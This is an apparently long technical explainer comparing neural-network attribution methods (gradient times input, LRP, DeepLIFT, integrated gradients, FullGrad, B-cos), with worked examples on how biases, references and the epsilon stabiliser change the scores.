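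A non-zero reference breaks the agreement even on this network. With a reference of (1, 1), the factors at $h_1$ and $h_2$ happen to stay at 1 and 0, but the input differences are now 1 and 0, so DeepLIFT's scores are 2 and 0. With a reference of (0, 2) the factors change as well. The reference pre-activations are −2 and 2, which makes the factors

$$\frac{3 - 0}{3 - (-2)} = \frac{3}{5} \quad \text{at } h_1, \qquad \frac{0 - 2}{-1 - 2} = \frac{2}{3} \quad \text{at } h_2.$$

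The multipliers become −0.8 and 1.4, and the scores are −1.6 and −1.4. The scores sum to −3 because the output is 3 and the output at this reference is 6. The first input was strong evidence for the output and is now evidence against it. Both results are valid, but the first explains why the output is 3 instead of 0, and the second explains why it is 3 instead of 6. Of the three methods, only DeepLIFT lets the user choose between these comparisons, by setting the reference.

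### How LRP's denominators cancel

Writing out LRP's score for $x_1$ at the input (2, 1) in full shows how its divisions disappear:

$$\frac{x_1 \cdot 2}{z_1} \cdot \frac{h_1 \cdot 1}{y} \cdot y = \frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{3}{3} \cdot 3 = 4 .$$

The $y$ in the denominator cancels because LRP sets the output's relevance to $y$. The $z_1$ cancels against $h_1$ because an active ReLU leaves its pre-activation unchanged. This leaves the input times the weights along the path, $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 1$, which gradient times input also computes.

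Two papers from 2016 proved that LRP reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks. In the earlier one, which first appeared in May, Shrikumar and colleagues work through LRP's rules for pooling, weighted sums and activation functions. For two weighted sums in a row, they show that the activations of the layer between cancel, because each appears in both a numerator and a denominator. They treat the ReLU separately because LRP passes relevance through it unchanged, while backpropagation multiplies by its slope. The two agree when the neuron is active, since the slope is then 1. An inactive neuron has an activation of 0, so it receives no relevance from the layer above.

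Kindermans and colleagues published the other proof in November. Like the general proof for modified gradients, it uses induction from the output downward. They handle inactive neurons by summing only over active ones.

Shrikumar and colleagues state their result for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is too broad. The slope equals the output-to-input ratio, $f'(z) = f(z)/z$, only when $f(z) = az$, with one constant $a$ for positive $z$ and possibly another for negative $z$. The leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, has this form. A ReLU capped at 6 is also piecewise linear, but at $z = 8$ its output-to-input ratio is 0.75 and its slope is 0. The paper's step-by-step argument is correct, but it covers only the ordinary ReLU.

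According to the same paper, DeepLIFT gives "similar results" to LRP when all biases and reference inputs are zero. Ancona and colleagues later proved that the results are identical for the Rescale rule.

The cancellation also removes the reason for LRP's stabiliser on these networks. A neuron's relevance on a ReLU network is its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The earlier neuron with a pre-activation of 0.01 can therefore have a relevance of 3 only if that gradient is 300, in which case the large shares it passed on, 600 and −597, are correct. Gradient times input gives the limit of epsilon-LRP as epsilon goes to zero without division, so, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the numerical problem never arises.

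### Why the scores add up to the output

Gradient times input does not satisfy completeness in general, but here it does. The reason is that scaling the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number $c$ scales its output by $c$. Weighted sums without a bias have this property, and so does the ReLU, because multiplying $z$ by a positive number never changes its sign. A chain of such steps has it too:

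$$F(cx) = c\,F(x) \qquad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

This is positive homogeneity. In the worked example, doubling the input to (4, 2) doubles the output to 6. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then takes one line. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(cx) = F(x),$$

and setting $c = 1$ gives completeness: the sum of all the gradient times input scores is the output. Since LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference give the same scores, theirs sum to the output as well.

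By the theorem, gradient times input cannot fail on a bias-free ReLU network the way it does on $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. If all the partial derivatives of the network are zero at some input, the attributions sum to zero, and the output is also zero.

Integrated gradients with a zero reference also gives scores of 4 and −1. It averages the gradient along the path from zero to $x$, which consists of scaled-down copies $\alpha x$ of the input. Scaling keeps the sign of every pre-activation, so the same neurons are active all along the path and the gradient is constant. The average therefore equals the gradient at $x$.

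Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove a more general version. If scaling the input by $c$ scales the output by $c^k$, for some $k \geq 1$, then

$$\text{integrated gradients}_i = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Without its bias, the squared-ReLU network has $k = 2$ rather than 1. When both neurons are active, it computes $(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_1 + 2x_2)^2$, which is 17 at (2, 1). Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero reference all give scores of 10 and 7, while gradient times input gives 20 and 14, twice as much. Removing the biases therefore makes the three methods agree only if the activation function is also linear on each side of zero.

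### What the shared scores assume about noise

Kindermans and colleagues prove the equality in an appendix. Their paper is about noisy data, and the equality extends the paper's conclusion from one LRP rule to gradient times input.

They start from a model that neuroscientists use for brain recordings, in which each observation mixes a signal relevant to the task with distracting patterns and random noise. A linear model trained on such data has to recover the signal and also cancel the distractors, and the second job shapes its weights. A small example makes the consequence visible. Let $s$ be the signal and $n$ a distractor, and suppose the two inputs are

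$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n.$$

The weights 1 and −1 recover $s$ exactly. With $s = 2$ and $n = 3$, the inputs are 5 and 3, and all three methods give scores of 5 and −3. These are the exact terms the model adds to get 2. But the second input contains no signal, and the distractor contributes 3 of the first input's 5. Someone who reads the scores as showing where the signal is would be misled.

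In the paper's framework, an explanation rule measures relevance from a root point, an input at which the neuron's weighted sum is zero. The z-rule uses the all-zero input as its root point, so it treats the whole input as signal. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the rule implicitly assumes noise-free data in which every input direction is informative. They consider it safer for explaining neurons in higher layers, citing earlier work that found less noise there.

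To test this, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0 to 0.8. They compared heatmaps from the z-rule, the plain gradient and two new rules. One of the new rules, the $a^+$-rule, estimates the signal direction from the data by regressing each input on the neuron's output. The z-rule's heatmaps were crisp without noise and got worse as the noise increased. The plain gradient's heatmaps had a noisy background even without added noise but stayed fairly stable as noise was added. Noise affected the two new rules much less than the z-rule.

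The evidence is thin. The evaluation, described in the paper as preliminary, used one small network and judged the heatmaps by eye. Some of the effect also follows from the formula, since noise in a pixel must also appear in a score that is multiplied by that pixel's value. The z-rule's heatmaps are crisp for the same reason. A pixel with value 0 gets a score of 0 however much the network depends on it, so the background of a clean digit stays blank.

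Giving zero-valued pixels a score of 0 can hide useful information. For an image of a four, the plain gradient highlighted the gap between the two upper strokes, where added ink would turn the digit into a nine. On a clean image, the pixels in the gap are 0, so their z-rule scores are also 0. DeepLIFT with a zero reference also gives them a score of 0, because they do not differ from the reference.

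### Networks built without biases

Hesse and colleagues removed biases to get good attributions with little computation. They were interested in attribution priors, which are training penalties that discourage a network from relying on the wrong features. Such a penalty needs a new attribution at every training step, and integrated gradients takes roughly 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for each one. On a positively homogeneous network, one evaluation gives the same result.

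They trained three well-known image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones. The gap is the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Gap with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
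| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 without normalisation layers | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap almost disappears, and what is left comes from approximating the integral numerically. Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues found this drop surprisingly small and suggest that the network may learn to compensate by averaging over a layer's values, but they did not test this.

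Using a single gradient saves a lot of computation. They compared their method with expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over several references. When training a ResNet-50 with an attribution prior, one iteration took 0.0086 seconds with the single gradient and 1.12 seconds with expected gradients using 32 references. They chose 32 because, on a small medical dataset, expected gradients needed about that many references to match the single gradient's results. With more references, expected gradients did slightly better.

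Homogeneity changes the model's behaviour as well as its explanations. Multiplying an image's normalised pixels by a factor between 0 and 1 lowers its contrast and shrinks all class scores by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. As a result, the bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy on low-contrast images, while the ordinary one lost a lot. But a bias-free network always outputs zero for an all-zero input, so it cannot learn a default answer. Hesse and colleagues also warn that the zero reference is built in and tends to give low scores to features whose values are close to zero.

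The loss is larger in top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, report 75.81% for a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation and 73.51% when it also has no biases. They also tested whether bias-free networks are easier to explain. Their benchmark divides each image into patches, deletes them one at a time, and checks whether deleting the patches with the highest attributions causes the largest drops in the class score. They first fine-tuned the models on images with missing patches, so that the test images would resemble the training data. Removing the biases improved the results of almost all the attribution methods. However, less accurate models also tended to do better on this test, so the biases may not explain the whole improvement.

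Scores that add up exactly can still be hard for people to read. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, make this objection to bias-free ReLU networks and also argue that their accuracy can drop significantly. They work with B-cos networks, which replace each weighted sum with

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}\; \hat{w} \cdot x,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a setting, usually 2. A neuron responds strongly only if its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights, which pushes the weights to resemble patterns in the images. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graphs, notes that ReLU networks can also be rewritten as an input-dependent weighted sum, but that their weights do not generally have this interpretation.

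B-cos networks also leave out biases so that their explanations are complete. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends this to normalisation layers, whose biases can otherwise significantly affect the decision. Arya and colleagues converted a trained ResNet-18 to a B-cos network and fine-tuned it, reaching a top-1 accuracy of 71.5% without biases and 71.2% with them. On a localisation test, which shows the network a grid of images and checks whether the attributions fall on the right one, it scored 87.6 without biases and 47.2 with them.

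The explanation that B-cos networks use differs from gradient times input, although both are complete. It treats the cosine as a fixed number, whereas the gradient also accounts for how the cosine changes with the input. For a single B-cos neuron with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4), the output is 1.8. The B-cos explanation assigns the inputs 1.8 and 0, while gradient times input assigns them about 2.95 and −1.15. The neuron is positively homogeneous, so both pairs sum to 1.8, but homogeneity does not determine how a method divides that total among the inputs.

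## ReLU networks with biases: LRP still matches gradient times input, DeepLIFT does not

On a ReLU network with biases, epsilon-LRP still gives the same scores as gradient times input, provided LRP's denominators include the biases. But in general these scores no longer add up to the output, and DeepLIFT Rescale can give different scores.

Ancona and colleagues require zero biases only when they equate LRP with DeepLIFT and when they discuss whether LRP's scores sum to the output. Sarpong and Commey's bias-free condition for the equality of LRP and gradient times input is therefore stricter than necessary.

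### The same network with biases

Take the two-neuron network from the previous section and give its hidden neurons biases of −1 and 2:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2 + 2), \qquad y = h_1 + 3h_2.$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the pre-activations are 2 and 1, so both neurons are active and $y = 2 + 3 = 5$. As long as both stay active, the network computes

$$y = -x_1 + 2x_2 + 5.$$

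The partial derivatives are −1 and 2, so gradient times input gives scores of −2 and 2. The scores sum to zero, although the output is 5.

LRP starts with a relevance of 2 at $h_1$ and 3 at $h_2$. The pre-activation of $h_1$ is the sum of 4 from $x_1$, −1 from $x_2$ and −1 from the bias. This sum is 2, which equals the neuron's relevance, so $h_1$ passes on these amounts unchanged. The pre-activation of $h_2$ is the sum of −2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and 2 from the bias. This sum is 1, but the neuron's relevance is 3, so each amount is multiplied by 3, giving −6, 3 and 6. The first input receives $4 - 6 = -2$ and the second $-1 + 3 = 2$, the same scores as before. The biases receive $-1 + 6 = 5$.

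Kindermans and colleagues treat each bias as the weight on an extra neuron with a constant value. A ReLU network with biases is then a bias-free network with additional inputs, and LRP and gradient times input agree on all inputs. The additional inputs also get scores, but a heatmap of the real features leaves them out.

### What the biases contribute

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give the exact size of the missing part. For any ReLU network with biases $b_j$,

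$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}.$$

The proof extends the one for bias-free networks. Scaling only the input no longer scales the output by the same factor, but scaling the input and all the biases together does. Doubling the example's input to (4, 2) and its biases to −2 and 4, for instance, doubles the output from 5 to 10. Euler's theorem, applied to the inputs and biases together, gives the formula. At the original biases of −1 and 2, the output's derivative is 1 with respect to the first bias and 3 with respect to the second, so the bias terms are −1 × 1 = −1 and 2 × 3 = 6.

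The bias terms add up to 5, the constant in $-x_1 + 2x_2 + 5$. A linear model has the same constant for all inputs, but in a ReLU network the constant depends on which neurons are active. At the input (1, 3), for example, $h_1$ is inactive and the network computes $-3x_1 + 3x_2 + 6$, so the bias terms add up to 6. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that ignoring the bias is therefore more harmful in a deep network than in a linear model.

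The bias terms in this formula are also the amounts that biases absorb under LRP. By equation 57 of Bach and colleagues, the bias of neuron $j$ absorbs the fraction $b_j/z_j$ of the neuron's relevance. On a ReLU network that relevance is $x_j\,\partial F/\partial x_j$, and $x_j = z_j$ if the neuron is active, so the bias absorbs

$$\frac{b_j}{z_j} \cdot x_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = b_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} = b_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}.$$

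The last step holds because a small change in the bias of an active neuron changes its activation by the same amount. For an inactive neuron, both quantities are zero.

This gives a simple test for LRP software. Automatic differentiation can compute the derivatives with respect to the inputs and the biases in the same backward pass. On a ReLU network, the input scores and all the products $b_j\,\partial F/\partial b_j$ must sum to the output, up to rounding and the effect of the stabiliser.

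### Making the scores add up

Some versions of LRP leave the bias out of the denominator, and their scores add up to the output. In the example, $h_1$ divides by $4 - 1 = 3$ instead of 2, so its relevance of 2 becomes 8/3 for $x_1$ and −2/3 for $x_2$. $h_2$ is active only because of its bias, so leaving the bias out gives a denominator with the wrong sign, $-2 + 1 = -1$. Its relevance of 3 becomes 6 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$, instead of −6 and 3. The total scores are about 8.67 for $x_1$ and −3.67 for $x_2$.

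They sum to 5, as intended, but the first input now has a large positive score even though raising it lowers the output. A bias at the output neuron makes the problem more obvious. Suppose the network computes $h_1 + 3h_2 + 100$. The inputs affect the output exactly as before, and the scores from gradient times input, DeepLIFT and LRP with biases in the denominators don't change. But LRP without biases in the denominators divides 105 among the inputs instead of 5, so the scores become 21 times as large, at 182 and −77.

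Bach and colleagues mention a milder option, which is to calculate the shares with the bias in the denominator and then redistribute the bias's share. For a linear classifier, they divide the bias equally among the features. Doing the same at each hidden neuron here adds −0.5 and 3 to each input's score, giving 0.5 and 4.5, which also sum to 5.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
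| Gradient times input | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| LRP, biases in the denominators | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| LRP, biases left out of the denominators | 8.67 | −3.67 | 5 |
| LRP, bias relevance shared equally | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT Rescale, zero reference | −3.33 | 2.33 | −1 |

The two versions that sum to 5 give different attributions to both inputs, and those for the second input differ in sign. Completeness fixes only the total, and nothing in the network determines which feature a bias should be attributed to.

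### Why DeepLIFT gives different scores

DeepLIFT's reference pass sets the inputs to zero but keeps the biases. In the example, $h_1$ has a reference pre-activation of −1 and $h_2$ of 2, so the reference output is $0 + 3 \cdot 2 = 6$. The Rescale factors are

$$\frac{2 - 0}{2 - (-1)} = \frac{2}{3} \quad \text{at } h_1, \qquad \frac{1 - 2}{1 - 2} = 1 \quad \text{at } h_2.$$

The multipliers are $2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} - 3 = -\tfrac{5}{3}$ for $x_1$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3} + 3 = \tfrac{7}{3}$ for $x_2$. Multiplying by the inputs gives −10/3 and 7/3. These add up to −1, which is the output (5) minus the reference output (6).

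All of the disagreement with gradient times input comes from $h_1$, which is inactive at the reference and active at the input. Its pre-activation rises by 3, from $-1$ to $2$, but its output rises by only 2, from $0$ to $2$. Rescale therefore multiplies each contribution to $h_1$ by $2/3$. Gradient times input multiplies it by 1, the slope of the ReLU at the input, where the neuron is active.

At the input (1, 3), the three methods agree despite the biases. There $h_1$ has a pre-activation of −2 and is inactive at both the reference and the input, while $h_2$ is active at both. Rescale's factors are therefore 0 and 1, the same as the ReLU slopes, and all three methods give scores of −3 and 9. In general, Rescale's factor differs from the ReLU's slope only at neurons that switch between active and inactive on the way from the reference to the input. If none switches and the reference is zero,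 all three methods give the same scores, which sum to $F(x) - F(0)$. Without biases, a zero reference makes every pre-activation zero, so no neuron crosses the ReLU's threshold on the way to the input, and the methods agree at every input.

Kindermans and colleagues represent the biases with an extra neuron. If the reference pass set this neuron to zero along with the inputs, every reference value would be zero, and Rescale would give the inputs −2 and 2 and the biases −1 and 6, as LRP does. DeepLIFT differs because it keeps the biases in the reference pass, so it compares the network's activations on the input with its activations when only the features are set to zero.

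### Thresholds and saturation

Shrikumar and colleagues built DeepLIFT to fix two failures of gradient times input, and in their examples of both, a bias makes a neuron switch. One concerns thresholds. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10).$$

It outputs zero up to $x = 10$ and then rises steadily. The score from gradient times input jumps:

| $x$ | Output | Gradient times input | DeepLIFT Rescale, zero reference |
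|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Just above the threshold, at $x = 10.1$, gradient times input attributes 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias. LRP with the bias in the denominator does the same. Rescale multiplies the input by a factor of $0.1/10.1$, which gives 0.1. Its score grows smoothly from zero because this factor, the average slope, also grows smoothly from zero.

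Shrikumar and colleagues claim only that DeepLIFT avoids jumps caused by biases. Its scores can still jump without them. For example, Rescale with a zero reference gives the same scores as gradient times input for the bias-free neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$, whose two contributions cancel at the input (1, 2). At (0.99, 2) the neuron is inactive and both scores are 0. At (1.01, 2) it is active, and the scores are 2.02 and −2. Their sum does not jump, rising only from 0 to 0.02.

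The other failure is saturation, when further increases in the inputs stop changing the output. The one-input network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ was an example. The version in the DeepLIFT paper has two inputs:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2).$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $i_1 + i_2$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1) the ReLU's pre-activation is −1, so its slope is zero and gradient times input gives both inputs a score of 0. Methods that delete one feature at a time also give both inputs a score of 0, because either input alone keeps the output at 1. LRP assigns the whole relevance of 1 to the bias of the output neuron.

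With a zero reference, the ReLU's input and output change by the same amounts as in the one-input network, so Rescale's factor is again ½. Each input gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the full change in the output.

In the 2016 version of the paper, Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the same failure with two inputs, both set to −1. A ReLU has an activation of 2 at the reference but is inactive at these inputs, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is zero, but DeepLIFT assigns one third of the fall to one input and two thirds to the other.

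Ancona and colleagues observe that the output of a trained network is often close to zero for an all-zero input, even with biases. A zero reference is therefore a reasonable choice for DeepLIFT, but the bias terms in gradient times input can still be large. For example, the saturated network outputs exactly 0 at the reference, yet its bias terms account for the entire output at (1, 1).

### Tests on digits and DNA

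The 2017 paper tested whether these failures matter in trained networks. Its main image experiment used a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST digits. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted each pixel's score for class 3 from its score for class 8. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels, or 20% of the image. They measured how far this shifted the log-odds from the original class toward the target class, using 1,000 test images of the original digit.

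DeepLIFT with RevealCancel, a rule the equalities don't cover, did best. Integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient times input, whether it averaged over 5 or 10 points. Shrikumar and colleagues took this as a sign that thresholds and saturation cause few problems on MNIST. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. The main text reports no advantage of Rescale over gradient times input on this task. There is little reason to expect one, because Rescale usually approximates integrated gradients well, and integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input.

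The other experiment used simulated DNA, so the right answer was known. Regulatory proteins bind to short DNA patterns called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the motifs of two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether GATA1 was present, whether TAL1 was present, and whether both were.

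For each test sequence, they found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores that each method gave to the letters in a match. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores on the TAL1 task and low scores on the GATA1 task, and stronger matches should score higher. On the task that requires both motifs, matches to both should score highly, and higher still when the motifs occur together. All the methods with a reference used the expected letter frequencies as that reference. For a fair comparison, gradient times input also multiplied the gradient by the difference between the input and these frequencies.

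Rescale scores reflected the strength of a match better than gradient times input scores did. Gradient times input scores rose suddenly when a match reached a log-odds of about 7, then varied little among stronger matches. As a result, weak matches could get very high scores. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute the sudden rise to the threshold problem, and a ReLU with a bias of −10 would produce a rise of this shape. Scores from Rescale and integrated gradients rose more gradually. Both methods average slopes between a reference and the input, so the benefit comes from that averaging and is not unique to Rescale.

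On the task that requires both motifs, Rescale had no such advantage. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale all occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, although the sequence contained both motifs. RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this. The paper's example of the weakness behind it is a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

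$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2).$$

At (3, 2), Rescale with a zero reference gives scores of 0 and 2. The larger input gets no credit, even though the output would fall to zero without it. Gradient times input and LRP must give the same scores because this network has no biases. Rescale can improve on them only where a neuron switches state.

Rescale was still useful in the convolutional layers. The least noisy combination used it there and used RevealCancel in the layers above. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional neurons act as motif detectors, and that the input to a neuron that does not fire may just be noise. Rescale gives such a neuron a factor of zero if it does not fire at the reference either.

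An earlier test, from 2016, compares Rescale with gradient times input more directly, because DeepLIFT did not yet have the RevealCancel rule. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plot, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns and gradient times input misses GATA. They say DeepLIFT did better because biases are often non-zero in practice. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the network without biases.

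The experiments show an advantage for Rescale on simulated DNA but none on digits. The method's developers ran them on small networks. The wide gaps between gradient times input and integrated gradients on Hesse and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers suggest that biases can have a much larger effect in other networks, but the gaps do not show which method is right. Rescale is still used in genomics. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* presents it as a correction for unstable gradients and calls the choice of reference sequence critical.

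### Should biases receive credit?

DeepLIFT never assigns importance to a bias, and Shrikumar and colleagues call the importance that gradient times input assigns to biases potentially misleading. The threshold example supports them, because gradient times input splits an output of 0.1 into 10.1 for the input and −10 for the bias, and a heatmap shows only the 10.1. A bias is the same for every input, so it cannot explain why the network treats two inputs differently.

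Srinivas and Fleuret argue the opposite. A linear model with $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, its weights and its bias, so a map with one number per input cannot summarise it. A piecewise linear network applies the same linear formula throughout each region of input space. A map that stays the same within each region, as the gradient does, has a property they call weak dependence. They prove that no map with one number per input can, in general, satisfy both weak dependence and completeness.

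Their example is a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The second input scores higher at (1.5, 1.5), although the output is more sensitive to the first at both points. The function drops to 0 when only one input is above 1, so no ReLU network can compute it exactly. But Rescale behaves similarly in the two-neuron network. Its multipliers are −1.67 and 2.33 at (2, 1) and −1.5 and 2.25 at (3, 2), although the network computes $-x_1 + 2x_2 + 5$ at both points.

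Whether this is a fault depends on what the scores are for. At (1.5, 1.5), most of the path from zero lies where the second input has the larger weight, so a method that explains how the output changed from 0 to its current value should give that input more credit. Srinivas and Fleuret instead want scores that describe the formula that applies at the given point.

Srinivas and Fleuret also object that DeepLIFT's scores depend on the baseline. With a reference of (2, 0), for instance, the saturated two-input network has an output of 1 in both passes, and Rescale gives both inputs a score of 0. They prefer to attribute part of the output to the network's parameters. For the one-input network $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x)$ with $a = b = 1$, they attribute 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$ at $x = 2$.

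This restores the sum but does little to solve the saturation problem. The bias $a$ is also 1 at $x = 0$, where the output is 0, so the output is now 1 because the input changed, yet the input's score is still zero. The jump at a threshold also remains, because the bias's score in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ goes from 0 to −10 when the neuron becomes active.

Srinivas and Fleuret's argument is stronger for a bias at the output. Changing this bias can shift a class score by any amount and change the predicted class, but it doesn't change the gradient or the attributions from gradient times input, LRP with biases in the denominators, or DeepLIFT. They count this insensitivity against gradient methods because a popular sanity check requires an explanation to change when the model's parameters are randomised.

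Because a list of bias terms is hard to read, they also propose FullGrad, which turns them into a picture. A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a map that can be enlarged to the size of the image. FullGrad takes absolute values, rescales each map to between 0 and 1, and adds them to the map from gradient times input. They report that it outperformed competing methods on two tests, one that removes pixels and one that also retrains the network afterwards. These tests evaluate the picture, whose values no longer add up exactly to the network's output, the property that motivated the method. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that FullGrad in practice also drops the bias terms of fully connected layers, and that nobody knows how to adapt it to tables or text.

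When there is a meaningful reference, DeepLIFT handles biases better for scoring features, because its scores measure how the features changed the output relative to that reference. Without one, gradient times input at least describes the network's local formula correctly, as long as the bias total appears next to the scores. In the two-neuron example, the gradient times input scores of −2 and 2 mean little without the 5 that the biases contributed, just as DeepLIFT's −3.33 and 2.33 mean little without the reference output of 6.

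## LRP with a large stabiliser or with other rules

Epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input only in the limit as epsilon goes to zero. The difference is negligible with an epsilon of $10^{-10}$, the default in LXT, but an epsilon of 0.1 can change the sign of the scores. Some other LRP rules don't reduce to gradient times input for any epsilon, because they treat positive and negative contributions differently.

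### What a finite epsilon does to the scores

If the stabiliser stays in the derivation, LRP's factor at a ReLU is

$$g_\varepsilon(z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z}{z + \varepsilon} & z > 0 \\[1.5ex] 0 & z \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

This factor is always less than 1, the slope of an active ReLU, and it falls as $z$ shrinks relative to $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is 0.99 at $z = 10$, 0.91 at $z = 1$, 0.5 at $z = 0.1$ and 0.09 at $z = 0.01$. Weakly active neurons therefore pass on much less than their share of the relevance.

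The factors multiply along each path. If $z = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at each of ten layers, about 39% of the signal remains, because $(1/1.1)^{10} \approx 0.39$. If $z = 0.1$ at each layer, only 0.1% remains. The damping therefore changes a heatmap's pattern as well as making it fainter, because paths through weakly active neurons lose more of the signal than paths through strongly active ones.

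The bias-free network from earlier, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2)$, shows how far this can go. At the input (2, 2.1) the pre-activations are 1.9 and 0.1, and the output is 2.2. An epsilon of 0.1 at the hidden neurons gives factors of 0.95 and 0.5:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Epsilon-LRP, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | −1.48 | 3.64 | 2.16 |
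| Epsilon-LRP, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.96 |

The first input changes from evidence against the output to evidence for it. There is some justification for this, because the second neuron is barely active. Raising $x_1$ by just over 0.1 would switch it off, after which the output rises with $x_1$. The gradient of −1 therefore holds only in a small region, and halving the neuron's influence gives that gradient less weight. But setting $x_1$ to zero would raise the output from 2.2 to 6.3, so the negative score had the right sign for that comparison.

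A fixed epsilon also makes the scores depend on how the network's weights are scaled. If we multiply the weights into the second neuron by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function and gradient times input gives the same scores, but the neuron's pre-activation rises from 0.1 to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its factor rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the LRP scores become −1.65 and 3.73. Sarpong and Commey caution that LRP gives equal scores to equivalent networks only for the standard rules on specific architectures. The epsilon rule fails to do so here, even though the network is very simple. Whether 0.1 is a large epsilon depends on the typical size of the activations, which can vary from layer to layer.

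### LRP-Flex and the argument for damping

Some users want the damping. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, train image classifiers to disregard the background, such as marks on a chest X-ray that can reveal which hospital it came from. For each training image, they compute an LRP heatmap and penalise any relevance outside the object. This requires a fast, differentiable LRP implementation, so they built one called LRP-Flex.

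Their derivation starts by dividing each neuron's relevance by its activation, $G_j = R_j / x_j$. Putting this into the epsilon rule gives a recursion for $G$:

$$G_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, A(z_j)\, G_j, \qquad A(z) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)}{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \varepsilon}.$$

This is the modified gradient of Proposition 1 with the finite-epsilon factor above. Bassi and colleagues call $A$ the attenuated step because it replaces the ReLU's slope, which steps from 0 to 1. $A$ equals that slope when $\varepsilon = 0$.

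Because $A$ depends only on the ReLU's output, the program only needs to store that output in the forward pass and override the ReLU's backward function. The code is about a tenth as long as the earlier implementation, which needed separate code for each architecture. LRP-Flex requires that ReLU is the only nonlinearity in the hidden layers and that the network does not reuse a ReLU module.

Bassi and colleagues prefer epsilon-LRP to LRP-0 because gradient times input gives noisy maps in deep networks, and the attenuated step reduces the noise from weakly active neurons. They also appeal to deep Taylor decomposition, which derives LRP's rules from a Taylor approximation at each neuron. In that theory, the epsilon rule has a smaller approximation error than LRP-0.

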